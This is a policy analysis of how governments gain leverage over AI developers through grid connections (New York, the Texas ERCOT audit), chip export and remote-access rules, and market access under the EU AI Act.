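New York's legislature passed a stricter data center moratorium in June. Governor Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). The bill's supporters were still rallying for her signature on December 2 (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

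### Texas holds back the connection itself

In Texas, state officials control the grid more directly. The state's Public Utility Commission oversees the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid and is not one of the six operators under FERC's orders.

By August 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests to connect about 474 GW of new demand, about 90 percent of it from data centers. Texas's record peak demand is a little over 90 GW. Many of the requests are speculative, and Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that much of the demand would never arrive. A 2025 state law already requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

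In June the commission approved a new process for the queue, in which ERCOT would study a first group of large projects, called Batch Zero, together and divide the available capacity among them. According to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), the threshold is 75 MW and the final transmission plan is expected in fall 2027. Most applicants had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 100 MW site that is $5 million, about what the site would earn in a day.

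The developer then submits a technical model of how its site will behave on the grid. ERCOT found only about 18 percent of the first 290 models acceptable as submitted. Before the site can switch on, it must also be included in a stability study, which ERCOT carries out every three months. A project that misses one study has to wait for the next, and a three-month delay costs $178 million in the Carnegie model. Finally, ERCOT has to approve when power starts to flow.

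On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in this process before letting any more proceed. The same day, ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped giving final approvals to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT (2026) told the commission that the pause held up 17 projects that needed only final approval, and that their combined peak demand was expected to reach 6,608 MW within five years.

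At the Carnegie rate, a three-month delay for that much capacity would cost nearly $12 billion. The real loss must be lower, since the sites will take years to reach full size and some of them mine cryptocurrency. Still, the governor put billions of dollars at risk with a letter that needed no vote or new law.

The pause did not apply to data centers already under construction with approval to connect, sites in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, or data centers that generate their own power and need no connection, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

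### An audit with no pass mark

The two parts of the Texas audit give officials very different amounts of discretion. One part checks whether a project meets the published requirements for Batch Zero. A developer has to show a deed or lease, for example, and may have to produce contracts with its builders or orders for equipment. ERCOT gives developers a chance to explain any inconsistency, then disqualifies projects that fail or do not answer.

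In September it provisionally put 204 projects with 66.4 GW of demand in its top category and 158 projects with 127.9 GW in a second group that needs more study. It left out 373 projects with 302.2 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. This part of the audit gave companies clear reasons for a decision and let them dispute it.

The other part covers effects on the community. ERCOT asks about tax breaks, water, noise, on-site power and who owns the project. Abbott's letter requires officials to deny a connection to any project that fails to comply with the audit, as Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains. ERCOT has published no standard for judging the answers, so a company can tell that it has to reply but not whether using a lot of water would count against it.

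State regulators conceded to a legislative committee in August that they have no explicit authority over these community questions, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). A developer might therefore win in court if ERCOT refused to connect it because of noise. But a company that sues to save a few months could easily lose more time than that to the lawsuit.

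The audit allows an unusual comparison of how data centers respond to requests for information with and without a threat of denial. Texas had struggled to get information from data centers about their water use, and Abbott complained that some had ignored an earlier survey. By December 3, with connections at stake, 95 percent of the projects in the audit had replied to a questionnaire of more than 250 questions. ERCOT then asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers and made clear that this was optional. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six were open to it.

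Companies had more reason to resist the request to publish, because disclosing exact locations publicly worries them more than telling ERCOT in confidence. But the gap is so large that the threat probably explains much of it. ERCOT has now dropped the request to publish exact locations. Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman has since tried gentler pressure, suggesting that publication would help companies look like good neighbors before the legislature meets.

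ERCOT is due to report by December 10, and the commission will discuss the results on December 17. As of November 28, there was no public sign that the pause on connections had ended. A company that passes may still face a moratorium. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election and takes office in January, has promised one until the legislature enacts stricter laws.

Her promise raises q, the chance that a company loses its connection even after complying. Companies still answered the questionnaire because doing so took little effort. If Texas had asked for something expensive, such as a new power plant for every site, many might have refused, because Abbott could not guarantee that his successor would honor the deal.

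### Cheaper power for Chinese chips

Some Chinese local governments have used electricity prices to influence which chips data centers buy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for large data centers using domestic chips. Data centers using foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, did not qualify. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, so the exact terms are uncertain.

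This selective grant favors some chip suppliers over others. The data center gets its power either way, and the local government pays it to choose chips from Huawei or another Chinese company. Those chips generally use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so the subsidy also offsets part of what the buyer loses by choosing them.

An American state would get less from the same offer. In the Carnegie model, a 50 percent rise in power prices costs a US site $221 million, so a 50 percent cut should be worth about the same, or 2 percent of the site's value. A buyer would probably not give up much better chips for that saving. Chinese buyers already have trouble getting Nvidia's best products, so cheaper power is more likely to sway them.

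China also has less reason to ration connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. A local official there can't threaten a data center developer with a long wait for power as convincingly as an official in Texas can, so offering a discount may be a better way to gain influence.

### What happens when developers make their own power

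Developers in the United States are increasingly avoiding the grid, at least at first. They expect to use on-site power at about 30 percent of planned data centers, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. xAI's first Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, and Meta plans to generate 400 MW of its own power in Ohio. The Texas pause made on-site power more attractive because a site with no grid connection did not need ERCOT's approval.

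Developers that generate power on site still depend on turbine suppliers. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028. Buyers of large turbines wait two to three years or more, about as long as they would wait for a grid connection. Smaller turbines arrive sooner but are also becoming scarce. A company that orders turbines only after an agency threatens it may receive them too late to help. Companies that ordered early, or can pay others for their place in line, have a better alternative to the grid.

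Most operators also plan to join the grid eventually, because generating their own power costs more and works less well for very large sites. Starting on turbines gives a developer more time, but it still wants a grid connection and can't ignore the people who control access.

The savings from staying partly off the grid may shrink too. Under a PJM proposal, a retail customer could subtract at most 50 MW of its own generation when the operator calculates the customer's grid use, with some exemptions for existing arrangements. A 300 MW data center with 300 MW of turbines would then count as a 250 MW user, even if it normally drew nothing from the grid.

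Gas turbines need fuel delivered to the site, and FERC reviews new interstate pipelines. Burning the gas usually requires an air permit from a state agency. New York's pause covers air permits, so a developer there whose application was incomplete in July can't avoid the pause by buying turbines.

Texas also temporarily restricted data centers that supply their own power. On September 21, seven weeks after the pause on connections, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete. The earlier pause had exempted sites with their own power. For a developer with turbines on order, the new order raised the cost of a year's delay from roughly $190 million back to the full $543 million.

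The agency did not enforce the order consistently. Within days it mailed preliminary approvals for three gas power projects meant for data centers, according to a report by two environmental groups that Kern describes. Abbott's press secretary, however, said no permits had been approved. The agency later said it had suspended permits that had slipped through. It also shut down its automated filing system so that staff had to review each application on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

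Permitting resumed on November 16, after Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information, though the audit was unfinished. One of the first permits appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Projects that need only an air permit can now proceed, but those that need a grid connection are still waiting for ERCOT.

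## Chips and rented computing power

A data center with land, permits and electricity still needs chips, over which counties and state utility commissions have little influence. The US government decides which foreign companies may buy the best American-designed chips and, since November 2026, which may rent large numbers of them outside the United States.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

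AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties:

- Detectable: training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power.
- Excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users can't have the same capacity at once.
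- Quantifiable: officials can count chips and measure how fast they work.
- Made by a concentrated supply chain: one or a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

The paper rates each input on all four. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
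| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Governments struggle to restrict algorithms because anyone can easily copy a published idea. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the high rating for detectability more strongly for buildings than for individual chips and the people using them. Epoch AI can estimate the capacity of the largest campuses from outside. But in 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected the premises of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and questioned one of its executives. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese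 access to American chip technology* (2026). CNN's *Lies, spies and sex are just one part of the Nvidia story* reports that some analysts estimate Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, has bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. More than a year later, investigators are still trying to establish where the chips went.

Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than chips a buyer already has, because the provider keeps the chips. A cloud company in Malaysia can cut off a customer at once, whereas nobody in Washington can switch off a chip that smugglers have taken to China. American rules nevertheless concentrated on chip sales for years.

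Officials measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. TPP leaves out memory, so Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same TPP even though the H200 has more and faster memory. Any fixed limit also gives buyers a reason to look for chips just below it. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for chips they could not get, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

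The supply chain for the most advanced chips is still highly concentrated, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. The supply chain for the chips China uses is less concentrated. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects domestic products to take almost 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. That market share doesn't show whether China has enough chips.

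### From one company's products to a worldwide rule

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's best chips in August 2022 with an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. On October 7 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued general controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

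The October 2023 revision also barred companies from sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether the ban covered renting. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but apparently could rent them abroad, and data centers in Southeast Asia expanded to serve them. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies now lease about 65 percent of data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists third-party computing among the parts of the chip supply chain that remained open to China.

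In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters then faced almost no risk of punishment under the rule, although it formally remained in place for another eighteen months.

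Its replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies have to follow it while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

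### How the November 2026 rule works

Suppose a supplier wants to sell H100 chips to a data center in Germany. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out what it has to do:

1. It finds out whether the data center serves companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is in one of these countries. So does a customer from any country that trains models for such a company or provides models to it.
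2. It adds up the compute those companies can use at the data center and at any sites linked to it. Sites count as linked if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the connection is only digital.
3. If it knows that the total is above 12 million TPP, it needs a license before it ships the chips.
4. It keeps evidence of the data center's own customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data center won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

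National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold of 12 million total processing performance (TPP) into a number of H100 chips. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of eight gives a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. These fit into 95 servers of eight chips each. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the installation needs about 1 megawatt before cooling.

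This threshold is small by the standards of frontier AI. The 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus in March 2025 would have been about 260 times the threshold, counting each as an H100. It takes only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to reach it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice the threshold's computing power each year without a license.

An older test also applies. BIS says that its 2023 controls already require a license if a company from a restricted country uses more than 50 percent of a data center's compute. The table shows how both tests apply to a Chinese company that rents H100s in Germany, assuming that the data centers have no other customers from restricted countries.

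| What the Chinese company rents | TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 of 10,000 chips at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 of 10,000 chips at one site | 12.7 million | Yes, above the threshold |
| 400 chips at each of two large linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes, above the threshold together |
| 700 of 1,000 chips at one site | 11.1 million | Yes, as the main user |

A foreign data center that starts renting computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company needs authorization even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that were doing so before the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts compute that only runs commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show.

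### Where officials have discretion

The threshold determines when a company needs a license, but BIS will decide case by case whether to grant one. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify which factors BIS will consider or what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no license when the 90 days end.

This gives officials a lot of leverage over a Malaysian data center that rents mostly to Chinese companies. The data center could look for other tenants, but one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. The owner might accept expensive conditions, such as tracking devices or limits on what its tenants train, if it believed that doing so would secure the license.

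Older contracts also give officials leverage. BIS interprets its 2023 rule as covering the main users of data centers, which suggests that some past rental deals were illegal, and it encourages companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about those deals contestable, but a data center owner may still prefer to stay on good terms with an agency that could investigate its past contracts.

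A court might decide that BIS has exceeded its authority. The bureau once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it more authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. In the compliance condition, a good legal case lowers p, but it helps a data center less if its chip suppliers refuse to deliver while the case is in court.

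Companies also have to guess which part of the administration will prevail. BIS's announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. CNN reports that the Treasury secretary had publicly accused the Commerce Department of delaying action against Megaspeed. A company that expects Commerce to be lenient may find that another department makes the decision.

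### An advantage for American cloud companies

The rule also requires a license for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. No license is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the supplier must report these shipments to BIS each month.

Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each build a 100 MW data center in Johor and order the same chips. Microsoft can receive them without a license, but the Malaysian company has to wait for BIS to grant one, even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. In the Carnegie model of an American site, a three-month delay costs $178 million. The loss in Johor might be similar, since a data center's value depends mostly on the revenue from its chips.

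This exemption is granted by nationality, so it favors Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle over local companies and over European or Japanese ones that want to expand in the region. One security argument for it is that the US government can inspect and punish American companies more easily. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude sign of how well it checks its customers, and a foreign company can't qualify for the exemption by checking them better.

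The advantage is limited because the exclusion covers only the license requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company still needs a license to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese customer. Tom's Hardware reports that Oracle has agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Even if all the chips were H100s, the deal would be more than 130 times the threshold.

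The United Arab Emirates gets better terms than the five countries. BIS presumes it will approve most shipments there, and some listed recipients need no license. The data center control does not apply to facilities in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. The rules thus give developers a reason to build in places Washington favors, which makes relocation harder.

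### Licenses for a share of revenue

The Trump administration restricted rentals but allowed some direct chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips sold there. That December President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent share.

Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications for certain chip sales to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will deny them. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales won't delay orders from American customers. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers for use in the United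 States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment in the United States before export.

The testing requirement helps the government collect its share because it makes the chips, which come from Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. A day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Importers can often get duties refunded when they re-export goods, but the proclamation rules out refunds of this duty.

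The proclamation does not mention China. A White House fact sheet gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of the chips the proclamation covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*. The January rule gives the same two examples. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges an import duty instead.

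Whether a chip company accepts such terms depends on what its other customers would pay. Suppose it can sell an H200 for $30,000 in China or $20,000 elsewhere. After a 25 percent charge, the Chinese sale still brings in $22,500, so the company accepts the charge. If another customer would pay $25,000, it sells the chip to that customer instead.

Charging for licenses also gives the government a reason to keep approving them, because every refusal costs it revenue. That makes a threat to refuse less credible, as owning part of a company does. Records that a House committee released show approvals for about 880,000 chips, more than a thousand times the number of H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the data center's suppliers need a license. The two policies are hard to reconcile if the aim is simply to limit Chinese computing power, but they make more sense if Washington wants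 to decide which chips China gets and to be paid for them.

The government could also use the duty as leverage over American developers. The proclamation exempts chips for data centers in the United States and lets the commerce secretary exempt other uses he decides will strengthen the domestic supply chain. The Carnegie tariff example suggests that if the president ended the data center exemption, a 25 percent duty would cost a 100 MW site about $215 million, more than a three-month delay in getting power would cost.

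### China limits what its companies may buy

An American license does not guarantee a sale, because China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase of Nvidia H200 chips separately. Around August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, although their American licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that Beijing wants companies to keep most of the rest outside the mainland. Companies may use the chips in Hong Kong, but the city has little spare electricity or data center space.

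The Chinese government summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security holes in the H20, a weaker chip. It has also barred state-funded data centers from using foreign chips. These measures protect the market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. They also reduce Washington's leverage, since threatening to withhold chips has little effect if Beijing already keeps most of them out.

Beijing can't refuse all of Nvidia's chips without hurting its own AI developers. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models, but most still train on Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware interprets the 10,000-chip allowances as a compromise that lets leading labs continue training while leaving most other work to Chinese chips. This fits the numbers, though China has not published its reasons.

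Nvidia is caught between the US and Chinese governments. Around August it had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mainly for Chinese customers. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). So the licenses bring in little revenue for now, even though the US government has approved hundreds of thousands of chips.

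### Chip sellers and cloud companies as enforcers

BIS can't inspect every server room abroad, so the November rule makes companies check their customers. The chip supplier checks the data center, the data center checks its tenants, and BIS can ask to see the evidence. This is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, with chip suppliers and data centers collecting the information.

The Financial Times reported that Nvidia has gone further, telling its cloud partners worldwide to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. It reportedly gave the instruction only verbally and only for new contracts. The instruction would keep any one Chinese tenant from becoming a data center's main user under the 50 percent test. It is stricter than that test because it limits the combined share of all Chinese customers.

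In late November 2026, Nvidia also said it would require some AI data centers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. Nvidia has its own reasons to be strict, since Congress is investigating its dealings with Megaspeed and many of its foreign sales need the Commerce Department's approval.

Private enforcement can reach further than the law and is harder to challenge. A Chinese startup that wants to rent 500 chips is below the federal threshold, but a cloud company might turn it away to stay within Nvidia's quota, and the startup would have no license decision to appeal. Other customers pay for the added risk. One of CNBC's sources said someone proposed that the Chinese developer Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

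### Compute that governments hand out themselves

Governments can also supply compute to users they choose. Sastry and colleagues call this allocation, and mention subsidized access for those outside the big technology companies. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives selected researchers time on public and donated private systems. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips.

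Public programs give officials the most leverage over users that can't afford to rent. A university lab with no other source of chips might agree to publish its results or work on safety in exchange for the use of a few hundred. A frontier developer would lose almost nothing by declining, because the whole Bristol machine has less than 3 percent as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. A government could gain influence over frontier developers this way only if it built on a much larger scale, or if private compute became so scarce that these developers needed public chips too.

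Governments can also exert influence through the choice of hardware. When China bars foreign chips from state-funded data centers, it creates customers for Huawei, whatever research those centers do.

### Smuggling makes chips scarce and expensive

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He added in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). In Texas, investigators broke up a network that had allegedly tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Mahadik, *Jensen Huang controversy*). In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including the founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, over the alleged smuggling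 of $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of computing hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, so $2.5 billion would equip a data center of about 80 MW. That is enough for serious AI research, but far less than Colossus 2's 1,246 MW. The cases also cover only the smuggling that investigators found.

Prices give some idea of how well the controls work despite smuggling. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China. At that price, a company gets about a fifth as many chips for its money. If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers should have brought the price down. But this is one reported price, and the premium also gives smugglers a strong reason to keep trying.

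### Whether China can replace American chips

Huang argues that blocking sales gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and helps them improve, whereas selling to China would make its developers depend on American technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry either way, so American chips only help its AI developers in the meantime. Each has a commercial interest in his position, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

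Amodei and Huang disagree mainly about whether American sales would slow China's chipmakers. China rationed the H200 when Washington offered it, which supports Amodei on one point, that the United States cannot make China dependent simply by selling it chips. Huang can point to how quickly Chinese suppliers have grown since the controls began. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, also argued that free access to Nvidia chips would make domestic ones much harder to sell, according to a leaked transcript whose authenticity his company has not confirmed.

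China still can't make enough AI chips. The Financial Times put its supply for 2026 at up to 3.5 million, including about a million made abroad, against demand for well over 5 million. According to the same transcript, DeepSeek wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. The November rule is meant to keep supply short by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. American leverage is likely to shrink as Chinese production grows, but for now the shortage leaves Chinese developers with a poor alternative to American chips, especially for training.

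### Training spread over many sites

A developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting a little compute in many places. To assemble 100,000 H100s in groups of 757, it would need 133 data centers, but the rule would count their combined capacity if they worked as a linked system. Splitting a training run also slows it down, because the chips must exchange results over longer distances. Methods that exchange results less often reduce the delay.

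The outcome is less certain if the data centers have different owners. A Chinese company could connect its rented servers itself, perhaps through several front companies, without telling any of the owners. Each supplier might then believe that its customer is below the threshold. Customer checks should catch careless attempts, but the rule depends on someone noticing that many small customers are the same company. This tactic would be much less useful for avoiding limits on a 1 GW campus, because a site that large can't be hidden.

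### Cheaper AI and the limits of chip control

Even a perfectly enforced limit covers less over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If running a service at a certain level of ability takes 100,000 H100s today, and the number of chips it needs falls at the same rate, it would need about 7,700 in a year and about 590 in two years, which is below the November threshold.

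This calculation probably exaggerates the speed. Epoch AI measures the cost of using models, and part of the fall may come from cheaper chips and lower prices rather than fewer calculations. The cost of training can fall at a different rate. But even if the threshold were several times higher or lower, the date would move by only months, because a cost that falls 13-fold a year halves about every three months.

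Developers at the frontier also benefit from more efficient methods. If a new method halves the number of chips needed to build a model, a company with 200,000 chips can use it to build something that a company with 10,000 still can't. Chip controls can therefore preserve a country's lead in the newest abilities and in how many copies of a model it can run, even as older abilities spread. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the controls do little about specialized models that need few chips but could still be dangerous.

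The size of that lead is uncertain. Goel reports that Moonshot's K3 model performed nearly as well as the most advanced American models, which could mean that Chinese developers have learned to work with less compute. But Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has accused Moonshot of training its models on high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If he is right, K3's performance is partly due to the gap that BIS has just tried to close. Better evidence should come after February 17, when data centers abroad will need licenses to keep renting large numbers of chips to Chinese developers.

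## Access to consumers and other customers

A developer that has chips and electricity still needs permission to offer its model to customers. A government can control this market access at three separate gates:

- Release to the public, through chatbots and apps that anyone can use.
- Sale to businesses, which often build the model into their own products.
- Sale to government agencies, where the state is itself the customer.

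The easiest market for a government to close is its own, because an agency can simply stop buying. Australia barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 but left everyone else free to use it. Direct government sales are usually small, however. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four American developers were worth up to $200 million each, whereas NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion a year. Agencies may also disagree about whether to keep using a developer. The Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic in 2026 while the National Security Agency (NSA) kept working with it, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

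A government can use market access as leverage even if it has no data centers at home, as long as the developer wants to keep its customers in that country. It can tell internet providers to block a site, press Apple and Google to remove an app, or penalize local businesses that use a banned model. The European Union hosts little of the world's AI compute, but its AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model there, wherever the company is based.

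### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She argues that a large market's rules can spread abroad without a treaty. Companies may follow the strictest major market's rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. She calls this the de facto effect. Other governments may then copy the rule into their own laws, which she calls the de jure effect. She gives five conditions for the de facto effect, and AI models meet some of them better than others.

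Control over market access gives a government leverage only if the market is large. Few developers would readily give up the EU, which has about 450 million people. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 120 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2025.

The Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It is less clear whether the office can check what developers tell it. An open letter notes that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them (described in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

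The standards also have to remain stricter than those elsewhere. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that these rules were especially likely to change how large American companies behave worldwide, but nobody can test that prediction until the rules apply.

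Bradford's fourth condition is that the rules cover something that cannot easily move. Investors can move their money to another country, but consumers rarely move abroad to use a different AI product. A developer that serves Europeans therefore can't escape European rules by moving its headquarters or its servers. Some users can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, but a developer can't build a large business on users it is supposed to block.

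Finally, the product has to be costly to split by region. Frontier models meet this condition because training one is too expensive to repeat for Europe, so a rule about training data, testing or security affects the model that everyone uses. The services built on these models mostly don't meet it, since developers can easily vary labels, age checks and launch dates by region. When OpenAI answered Italian regulators in 2023, it let users worldwide turn off their chat history, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check in Italy. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules on how developers build and test models.

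But developers can also withhold products from Europe while releasing them elsewhere. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Google had launched its Bard chatbot in the EU months after launching it elsewhere, and Apple delayed its AI features there. These companies were mostly responding to privacy and competition law, since the AI Act's duties did not yet apply.

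It is also hard to tell how much of the developers' conduct is due to the EU. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Several had published safety policies before the code existed, so they might have done much of what the code requires anyway.

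### What the EU requires and how it enforces it

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. All developers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the AI. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, about a tenth of the number in a recent frontier training run.

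Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company of OpenAI's size, the maximum is about $2.1 billion. The Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

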